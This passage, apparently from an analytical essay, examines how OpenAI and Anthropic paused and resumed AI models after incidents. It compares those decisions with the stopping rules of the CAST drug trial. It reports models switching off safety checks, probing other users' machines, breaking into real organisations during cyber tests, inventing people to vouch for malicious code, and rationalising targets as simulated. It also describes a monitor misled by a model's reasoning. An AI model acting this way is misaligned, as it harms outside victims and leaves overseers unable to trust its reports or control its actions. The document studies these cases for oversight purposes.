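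The replay was an easy test in one respect, because OpenAI had built its new safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed. Gillen's shipbuilder is in the same position after fixing every leak that appeared on the lake. OpenAI claims that doing better on the tests drawn from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, which is the evidence one would want, but it gives no figures. It also acknowledges in a footnote that the model did not always repeat its original misbehaviour, partly because staff could not reconstruct the conditions perfectly.

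Much therefore depends on what "low-severity" means. OpenAI gives three examples of actions that the safeguards missed:

- The model started a second coding agent with its safety checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on.
- It noticed that a resource had disappeared, and went looking through other live machines assigned to the same user. It also tried to get into machines belonging to other employees, without good reason, and failed.
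- Faced with a machine full of stuck processes, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out before it took effect.

In two of these cases, the outcome was mild partly because something failed. That matters when adding up the damage, but the model's attempt matters more for predicting what it will do next month, because the command may run next time.

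OpenAI had a more explicit scale. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the GPT-5.6 system card applies "severity 3" to behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems or disguising actions to get past security controls. The scanner episode seems to fit this description. Trying to enter a colleague's machine for no good reason might also fit, depending on how strongly the colleague objected. OpenAI does not say whether it used this scale for the replay.

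OpenAI's other evidence is that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access. That is reassuring, but the period was only several weeks, use was limited, and the monitor being tested did some of the watching. OpenAI had also kept adjusting the system to interrupt users less. It says this did not weaken the safeguards but doesn't report replaying the incidents with the adjusted version.

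Fewer visible incidents can even be a bad sign. OpenAI reported incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, responded that it might worry more if later models appeared much better behaved, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that ordinary tests before release can't settle whether this has happened, and that doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

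The paused model announced what it was doing, which would help here. Training against circumvention could remove the announcements without removing the circumvention. It would therefore be useful to know whether the retrained model still told the user when it circumvented a restriction, but OpenAI does not report this, even for its three examples.

Because the standard was vague, the result was also easy to overstate. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reported that OpenAI had "addressed the vulnerabilities" behind the behaviour, but the company had claimed only to catch much more of it.

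### Whether a rule could have covered it

No criterion that OpenAI had published required this pause. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help trigger this halt, but misbehaviour does not. At a lower level of hacking ability, the framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, but only before "large-scale internal deployment", and this deployment was limited. The framework lists trying to escape a container (a kind of sandbox) as evidence that a model fails to follow instructions, but doesn't require a halt in response. If information suggests that safeguards aren't working, OpenAI promises to check it and review the safeguards.

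*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI may have had an unpublished rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers some internal use where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. It commits the company to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning "may no longer hold". Such a condition could serve as the trigger in a precommitted stopping criterion, but the framework does not require a halt when the condition is met.

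OpenAI says that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Test conditions never quite match real use, so a developer should start with limited access, monitor the model closely and keep the ability to pause it. This case supports the point about tests, since the existing ones missed the behaviour, partly because their designers had shorter tasks in mind.

But a stopping rule doesn't have to anticipate behaviour the way a test does. A rule such as "Pause access if the model deliberately gets past a security control" would have covered both the GitHub post and the scanner, without anyone foreseeing how the model would do it. So broad a rule might also have halted the restored model, which still switched off safety checks unnecessarily. Someone would still need discretion, though over a smaller question, either to decide whether that counted or to narrow the rule to serious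 breaches and decide which ones were serious.

The argument from unforeseen behaviour is much weaker for the decision to resume, because by then OpenAI knew what had gone wrong. Before running the replay, it could have written down how many sessions to use, what would count as a serious miss and how many misses it would accept. It could also have withheld some incidents from the people designing the safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework already calls for something similar, an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard against severe harm. If OpenAI set one here, it didn't publish it.

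### Who judged the model ready

OpenAI wanted to bring back this model, which had settled a famous conjecture and improved on a public benchmark. The company stood to gain from the model, and it also chose the replays, graded the misses and decided that the result was good enough. Its judgement may have been right, but readers have nothing to check it against.

The formal structure does little to separate the roles. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI does not say whether the group, the committee or the board had any part in this decision.

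A year earlier, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticised a post in which the company promoted "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and learning from their use (Fortune, 2025). He argued that it tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI paused this model without waiting for such evidence, which counts in its favour. His worry applies better to the restart, where "considerably more" is a low bar if those who want the model kept off bear the burden of proof.

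Within weeks, OpenAI showed that it could give outside investigators access. On the day it published its account of the pause, it concluded that agents it had been testing were probably involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack mainly to a research model from training runs begun in May and June, apparently not the one it had paused. METR (2026) recounts that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and calls the exercise "an excellent precedent".

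That incident had a victim outside the company, and the investigators published their findings more than six weeks after the attack. A wait that long would be hard to justify for every small internal pause. But OpenAI itself described the set of replays as small, and an outside reviewer could have read it much faster. The reviewer could have reported how many misses there were and whether the three published examples were typical, but could not have settled how many misses were tolerable, which is a question of values.

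## Claude's accounts of its own break-ins and Anthropic's response

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. The review found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth that its first search had missed.

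All four happened in tests of hacking ability built by an outside supplier, Irregular. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a piece of data hidden on a practice network. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. As is usual in such tests, Claude ran without the filters that block hacking in released models.

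| Model | What it did | What it took its target to be | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a company's system, then copied and altered user records | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the system stopped responding |
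| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulation | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's system | A simulation, until it recognised the company | It stopped of its own accord |

Nobody learned of these break-ins from the models, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed them. Opus 4.7 did disclose in its reasoning that the 433 people in a database were real users, but no human was reading the transcripts.

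### The July reading and its withdrawal

In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' own accounts. Mythos 5 and the research model had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the prompt gave them some reason to think so. Anthropic therefore said the models had acted on a false but "arguably" reasonable belief, and described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also expressed "cautious optimism" because the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

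According to the July account, Mythos 5 recognised early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then talked itself into believing it wasn't on the real internet. Anthropic said that, whatever the model believed, the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its main conclusion. It said it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness, which meant persisting with a task even when this could do harm.

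The two readings call for different responses. If Claude reasonably mistook the internet for a simulation, the main fix is to disconnect the test network, and an overseer has little new reason to distrust the model elsewhere. If Claude explained away the evidence so it could continue, it might do the same in any long task that it can't finish honestly. Overseers could use a log to confirm what PocketOS's agent admitted doing, but they can't use one to tell whether Claude believed what it wrote.

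### Checking what Mythos 5 said it believed

Anthropic's researchers first read the model's chain of thought, then questioned the model. They cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human, and recorded the model's answer. Around the time Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, this fell to about 15%, and it was near zero when the package went out, although the model had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real. If an overseer had asked late in the session, the model would have confidently denied any real-world effect.

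The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged harm in 13% of answers under ordinary questioning, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not see. Anthropic considers this a modest effect that suggests the model suppresses its concerns when it talks to people. The wording may also have encouraged speculation, since Anthropic found that changes in phrasing altered the answers in general. Either way, the 13% isn't a reliable measure of what the model believed. The researchers did read the private notes, so an overseer who wanted these extra admissions would have to mislead the model.

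When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of cases it took the admission back and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7% of cases. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

Another check tested whether the model could recognise the evidence at all. The researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it touched to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted about 1% that way during the incident. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about the session stopped it from doing so.

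Reruns gave evidence that did not depend on the model's account of itself. Many times, the researchers returned Mythos 5 to an earlier point in the transcript, changed what it saw there, and let it continue. If the model attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against the simulation should have made an attack less likely. When the researchers added signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs.

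The model changed its behaviour only when the system's output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, it never used its original route to publish the package, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. So the July reading was partly right, since the model did avoid targets it knew for certain were real. When it was less than certain, it acted as though any remaining chance of a simulation justified continuing. By the halting rule set out earlier, that would make sense only if the harm from continuing were hardly worse than what would be lost by stopping.

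Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, using a tool that translates them into ordinary language. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated. For 44 of those actions, the tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not express, but the tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

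None of this shows that Mythos 5 lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. AI graders classified most of the answers, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages. The evidence that the model's stated belief was a poor predictor of its behaviour is much stronger, because it comes from the reruns as well as the answers.

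### Admissions that change nothing

Mythos 5 also seemed to become harder to stop as it continued. When the researchers reminded it, immediately before a harmful action, which systems were within the task's scope, it stopped 90% of the time. That fell to 40% when it took three more turns after the reminder.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the same problem in a separate test. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented people to vouch for it.

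Anthropic reran that case too. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning in the model's notes that real people might be hurt cut the chance that it would start the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of reruns, or 5% if it saw explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found Mythos 5 often acknowledged, when asked, that continuing would cause harm, and then continued.

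Mythos 5 could give an accurate warning without acting on it, like the OpenAI model that announced it was bypassing a scanner. In these tests, though, Mythos 5 had worked for hours without anyone asking it anything.

### The research model's stop

The research model looked much better in July. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was inside a complete replica, and it later recognised a real company and withdrew. It was also more candid under questioning. When asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it agreed at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28%, it also concluded that the environment was real.

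The question was leading because it included the claim that the model had accepted the evidence for a simulation and explained away the rest. A model inclined to agree with the user might concede too readily. But Mythos 5 made such an admission only about 23% of the time when Anthropic questioned it at the key point in its own transcript, so questions about bias don't automatically produce agreement.

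The concession was accurate. Fresh copies of the research model interpreted 66% of the evidence from the original's testing as pointing to the real internet, while the original had interpreted only 31% that way. But the model made the admission only when asked, after it had reached the wrong conclusion, and nobody asked during the incident.

Its decision to stop may have been luck. When researchers reran the model from the moment it recognised the company, it withdrew within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Its chance of stopping in a longer session depends on whether each decision is independent of the last. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If the same line of reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the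 model's actual behaviour.

The researchers also asked the model what it would do if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said that it would not proceed, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The stated principle was sound but made little difference, because the model could always decide that it did not apply.

A simple change to the instructions worked far better. The researchers told the research model that if a failure in the environment made the task impossible, it could use a command to end the task and give its reason, without penalty. When the researchers reran it from the point where its original target went offline, it gave up within four turns every time.

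### A request to stop that nobody received

The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and issued a command to abort. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software running the test. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session, but in the meantime it looked for other ways to continue and broke into an outside organisation's machine.

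This happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The failed commands were the clearest self-disclosure in any of the four incidents, and an overseer could have acted on them without interpreting the model's beliefs. A rule that ends a session when the model asks to stop would have been enough, if the command had worked. The model's other reports would have been much less useful, because it never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission, and when researchers later asked, it always said it did.

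Opus 4.7 also claimed permission, in 75% of its answers. When asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. Its account of its motives was nevertheless better supported than Mythos 5's. It said it was attacking a real company because the company was part of the exercise, and its behaviour in reruns fitted that explanation. In unmodified reruns, it engaged the company's system about 69% of the time, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice prohibiting access cut the figure to about 23%, most of it harmless reading, and an explicit message from the user cut it to zero. An overseer could use such an explanation to find out which safeguard would work, but only by testing it.

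### When a monitor believes the model

Self-reports can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic ran the record of each session (the model's reasoning, its actions, their results and any user messages) through a monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated everything as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

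In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor would have caught the incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. Removing the chain of thought from every monitor would therefore remove some true reports along with the false reassurance. Running the monitor both with and without the chain of thought, and sending disagreements to a person, would preserve more of the evidence but create more alerts to review.

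### Whether newer models are safer

To find out how other models would behave, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. The share was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

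That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but not on the models before it. Opus 4.6 scored 21% and Opus 4.7 scored 22% in the same test, so the improvement seems to reflect Mythos 5 being unusually bad more than steady progress. Results were more encouraging in a second set of simulations, which tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox during ordinary programming work. Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 48%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

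Neither set reliably shows how often misconduct would occur in real use. The AI system that ran the simulations was trying to provoke it. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in the hacking exercises only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. A model that recognizes more tests may therefore look worse here, while one that behaves well because it suspects a test may look better than it is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

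The newer models were also more willing to criticise the conduct in the transcripts. When the researchers asked, both nearly always acknowledged that the reasoning was biased. But when Opus 5 took over the transcript just before the research model attacked its neighbours, it almost always went ahead with the attack, then acknowledged the bias when asked. It was mostly criticising another model's reasoning rather than its own, but a developer who measured only candour would still have rated it nearly perfect.

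Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. Before release, the company trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake and says it won't accept this sort of compromise as its models become more powerful.

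### What Anthropic halted

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three break-ins the next day. The halt followed another company's incident and a search of old records, and Anthropic cites no statement by Claude as the reason for halting.

Anthropic could decide to stop that early without taking a view on Claude's beliefs. Testing a model with its filters off is safe only if the test is isolated, and a short interruption disrupted so little that even a modest chance of failed isolation justified it. Anthropic cited no rule requiring it to stop, so it appears to have acted quickly and at its own discretion, in a case where the choice was easy.

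Anthropic suspended its own evaluations, but the halt did not cover everyone testing its models. Infobae dates AISI's test to 25–28 July, after the suspension. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so fixing the misconfiguration at Irregular would not have protected the people Mythos 5 then targeted.

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks. The company said it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic had only briefly paused its in-house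 tests of unreleased models. It set requirements that outside partners must meet before running such models without cyber safeguards.

About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. This cost more than a pause in testing alone would have. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Mills and Sabin mention no comparable criteria for restarting training.

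So most training had restarted before Anthropic publicly withdrew its July reading. The company may have changed its mind internally by then. Its repairs made sense on either reading, since a better sandbox contains a reckless model as well as a mistaken one, but they didn't correct biased reasoning. The best argument for resuming came from the later analysis, in which mild forms of biased reasoning did not increase during reinforcement learning. In Mythos 5's training they fell from 3.4% of episodes early on to 2.0% near the end. That suggests further training wasn't making the fault worse, although Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild forms are related to the incident.

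Anthropic has since installed monitors that halt a training or evaluation run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. This is a small-scale stopping rule set in advance, and it avoids the main difficulty in July because it does not depend on the model's statements. Anthropic reports that the monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but gives no catch rate.

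None of the halts Anthropic disclosed withdrew Mythos 5 from the organisations already using it. The company argued that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That argument is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models because, according to Kumari, its users are selected cybersecurity partners, whose legitimate work may well include attacking test systems.

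### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. If the term began with the announcement on 9 September, it would have ended in early November, but no findings appear to have been public by then.

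METR did publish other work on Anthropic that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal risk report of August. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR's report of 5 November examined how fast Anthropic was developing its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

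An independent investigation could test the part of Anthropic's explanation that is hardest to check from outside. METR wants such investigations to examine the "motives" behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its interpretation of that case. For the other three cases, outsiders still depend mainly on Anthropic's own analysis.

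## A drug trial stopped by rules set in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic each judged the evidence about their own models. Medical researchers have for decades used outside boards, which review drug trials while they run and compare the results with limits the boards agreed before any results came in. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), drugs that many doctors expected to save lives crossed the limit for harm, and the board stopped part of the trial in April 1989.

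### The trial and its boundary for harm

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Frequent extra beats are associated with a fourfold higher death rate. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats very effectively. Regulators had approved both for serious arrhythmias, and doctors increasingly prescribed them in the 1980s, although no trial had shown that suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

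*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how CAST tested this. The sponsor, a US government health institute, planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors whose arrhythmia caused few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra heartbeats. The investigators then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo. The main outcome was death from arrhythmia.

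The investigators had designed CAST to look only for a benefit. In March 1987, three months before enrolment began, the monitoring board met and asked for a stricter standard of evidence for benefit and an equally strict boundary for harm. It called the second boundary "advisory" because it did not want to be obliged to stop the trial if the results crossed it.

### How the board decided

The board first saw results in September 1988, for 1,147 patients. To stay objective, its members had chosen to see the two groups only as Drug X and Drug Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients and the other had 19 among 571, so the board could see a large difference without knowing whether the drugs were killing patients or saving them. Only about 5% of the expected deaths had occurred. The board made no recommendation, left the labels sealed and planned to meet again in six months.

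The group with 19 deaths was taking the drugs, and the difference between the groups had already crossed the boundary for harm. But clinics had not yet reported all their deaths. DeMets and Friedman calculate that the complete count would have been 22 against 10, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, the evidence for its decision would soon have weakened as the remaining reports came in.

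The trial's coordinating centre continued to tally the results each month, and in late January 1989 it warned the sponsor that they had become more extreme. The board held a conference call on 2 March and learned which treatment each group was receiving. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and check the clinics for unreported deaths. By the time the board met on 16 and 17 April, these checks had confirmed the trend, and the combined results for all three drugs had crossed the boundary.

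The board still had to decide what to stop. Most of the deaths were among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos, while the few deaths in the moricizine comparison slightly favoured the drug. It therefore recommended dropping the first two drugs and continuing with the third. The sponsor heard the same day and the investigators the next. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these figures for the two drugs:

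| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, plus cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), includes events that reached the investigators later. It compares 432 patients on encainide with 425 on placebo, and 323 on flecainide with 318 on placebo. Deaths from arrhythmia had risen to 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and other non-lethal problems were equally common in both groups, so counting milder problems would not have revealed the danger.

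### Why boards fix the rule before they look

People who have spent years on a treatment may discount bad news about it. In 1967, an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed that formal committees with outside experts monitor trials, because people closely involved in one might not judge its early results objectively. A stopping rule written in advance helps for a similar reason, since anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the data can choose one that the data just miss.

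Repeated looks at the data also cause false alarms. If a drug has no effect, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds one 5% of the time. If a board looked five times and the looks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Each look includes all the earlier data, so the actual chance is about 14%, according to 1969 calculations cited in *Sequential Analysis*. It rises to 37% after 100 looks and 53% after 1,000.

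Even specialists can get these figures wrong. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) puts the chance of a false positive at nearly 19% for five looks at the data. That is close to the figure for ten looks, which the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives as nearly 20%.

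The usual correction is to demand more evidence at each look. Statisticians express the gap between two groups as *z*, the difference divided by its standard error (roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce). A single test at the 5% level requires a *z* of 1.96 in either direction. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and comes down as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the value required at look *k* is:

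*z* = 2.04 × √(5 / *k*)

| Look | Share of the data | *z* required | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The multiplier of 2.04 keeps the total chance of a false alarm across all five looks at 5%. The test at the last look is only slightly harder to pass than an ordinary one, so the trial loses little by checking early.

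In a trial with two equal groups and 300 expected deaths, the rule requires the same gap between the groups at each look, about 35 deaths. After 60 deaths, that means a split of roughly 48 to 12, which would be extremely unlikely if the drug did nothing. After 300, it means about 168 to 132.

CAST's board eventually expected about 300 deaths of the kind it was counting. Its boundary must have been much less strict at the start than O'Brien and Fleming's, since a gap of 16 deaths between the two groups crossed it in September 1988. The board used Lan and DeMets's method, which lets a board choose how to spread its allowance for false alarms over the trial and add unplanned looks at the data. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, neither the gap of 24 in April 1989 nor the final gap of 27 would have crossed the boundary. More patients would have gone on taking the drugs unless the board had overridden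 the rule.

Requiring very strong early evidence of harm before stopping a trial makes it less likely that chance results will end the trial of a good drug, but it exposes more patients to a harmful drug. DeMets, Pocock and Julian therefore recommend requiring less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, particularly when a treatment is not yet in general use. In a heart failure trial they describe, the interim boundary for benefit was 3.5 standard errors throughout, while the boundary for harm was 2.6 at first and 2.3 later.

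### Where the board still has to decide

CAST did not have to halt when its results crossed the boundary, so the boundary was not a precommitted stopping criterion in the full sense. This discretion is normal. The FDA, the US drug regulator, advised in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) that a board will usually recommend stopping when results cross a boundary for benefit but is "not obligated" to. For example, a drug may be clearly effective, but a new safety problem may make its overall value uncertain. The FDA expects the sponsor to tell the board to use its own judgement in such cases.

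Boards have used this freedom in both directions. One trial gave beta-carotene and retinol to smokers and asbestos workers, hoping to prevent lung cancer. The treated group developed more lung cancer (relative risk 1.28), but the results did not meet the trial's criteria for stopping. The board still recommended ending treatment 21 months early because a Finnish trial had just found similar harm from beta-carotene, which a rule based only on the trial's own data could not have taken into account.

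In a trial of hormone therapy for women with heart disease, the treated group had 1.8 times the control group's risk of coronary heart disease after one year. The trial's board voted to continue, and by four years the relative risk was 0.99. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, in *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, report that blood clots did cross the stopping boundary. The board had participants informed of the risk and the protocol changed to reduce it, but did not end the trial. In a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, early results suggested that the drug was killing patients, but by the end of the trial it had reduced deaths by 15%.

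These cases don't show how often discretion works better than a rule, because experts picked them for their lessons, and a reversal as large as atenolol's is uncommon. Discretion can also lead to deaths, as the rest of CAST shows. When the trial continued with moricizine, the board added a placebo group to the two-week run-in, during which all patients had previously taken a drug. In April 1991, the board saw 12 sudden deaths on moricizine during the run-in and 3 on placebo. The results had not crossed the stopping boundary, and the board voted to continue for three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the board recommended stopping.

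Board members often disagree about whether to stop. In three of the nine trials that DeMets, Furberg and Friedman introduce, a second committee gave its advice before the final decision. An advisory boundary does not prevent such disagreements, but members who want to continue past it have to explain why to people who agreed to it beforehand.

### What AI developers could copy

The independent board is the easiest thing to copy from drug trials. In its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA recommends a written charter and says that members should have no continuing financial ties to a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee. It also says that people with strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. The FDA had not put this draft into effect by July 2026, and its regulations require a board only for some emergency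 research done without patients' consent.

CAST's board was in place before the first patient enrolled, whereas METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The timing mattered because the bad trend appeared in the first results the board saw. But even an independent board normally only advises, and the sponsor decides. CAST's sponsor was a public institute with no drug to sell, and a company whose income depends on the model under review would find the same advice much harder to accept.

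Developers could also define in advance what counts as harm. Their written thresholds mostly cover a model's abilities, and they could add confirmed misconduct. CAST shows why the definition should name the harm itself rather than a stand-in for it. Encainide and flecainide reduced the extra heartbeats that doctors had used to judge the risk of death, but increased the number of deaths. Similarly, a fall in confessions could mislead an AI developer if training has made the model confess less without making it behave better.

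Agreeing on a review timetable in advance would stop a company from postponing a review because a launch is near. Six months between reviews was too long even for CAST, where the monthly totals prompted the board's emergency call, so an AI developer might schedule reviews by number of sessions instead of by date. It would also have to correct for testing the data repeatedly. A dashboard that ran an uncorrected test at the 5% level every day for three months, nearly 100 times in all, would have more than a one-in-three chance of raising at least one false alarm if nothing had changed.

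### Where the comparison breaks down

Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly even when they take no drug, so no single death in CAST could show that a drug was responsible. Researchers could see the harm only by comparison with the placebo group. Before they added a placebo group to moricizine's run-in, the death rate in that period had looked higher than expected, but nobody could tell whether the drugs were the cause. AI developers have no placebo, and although they can compare a new model with an older one, the two differ in many ways at once and users may give them different work. Developers do have two advantages over doctors. They can often tell from a log that a model caused a particular harm, and they can rerun the same moment many times, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

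Doctors can also count deaths without much argument, whereas AI developers have no agreed measure of harm. Reviewers could disagree even about the actions that OpenAI classed as low severity. Even with an agreed measure, a boundary like CAST's is crossed only after harm has accumulated. By the time the board acted, 78 patients in the two comparisons had died, 56 of them on the drugs. If an AI system's first serious failure could be a disaster, an overseer would have to act on near misses or on an estimate of the risk.

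Another difference is that some models, unlike patients' hearts, behave better when they expect scrutiny, as Kimi K3 did when told that a human auditor would review its changes. A scheduled review could therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary work, unless the board samples sessions that gave the model no sign of a review.

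## OpenAI's training pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

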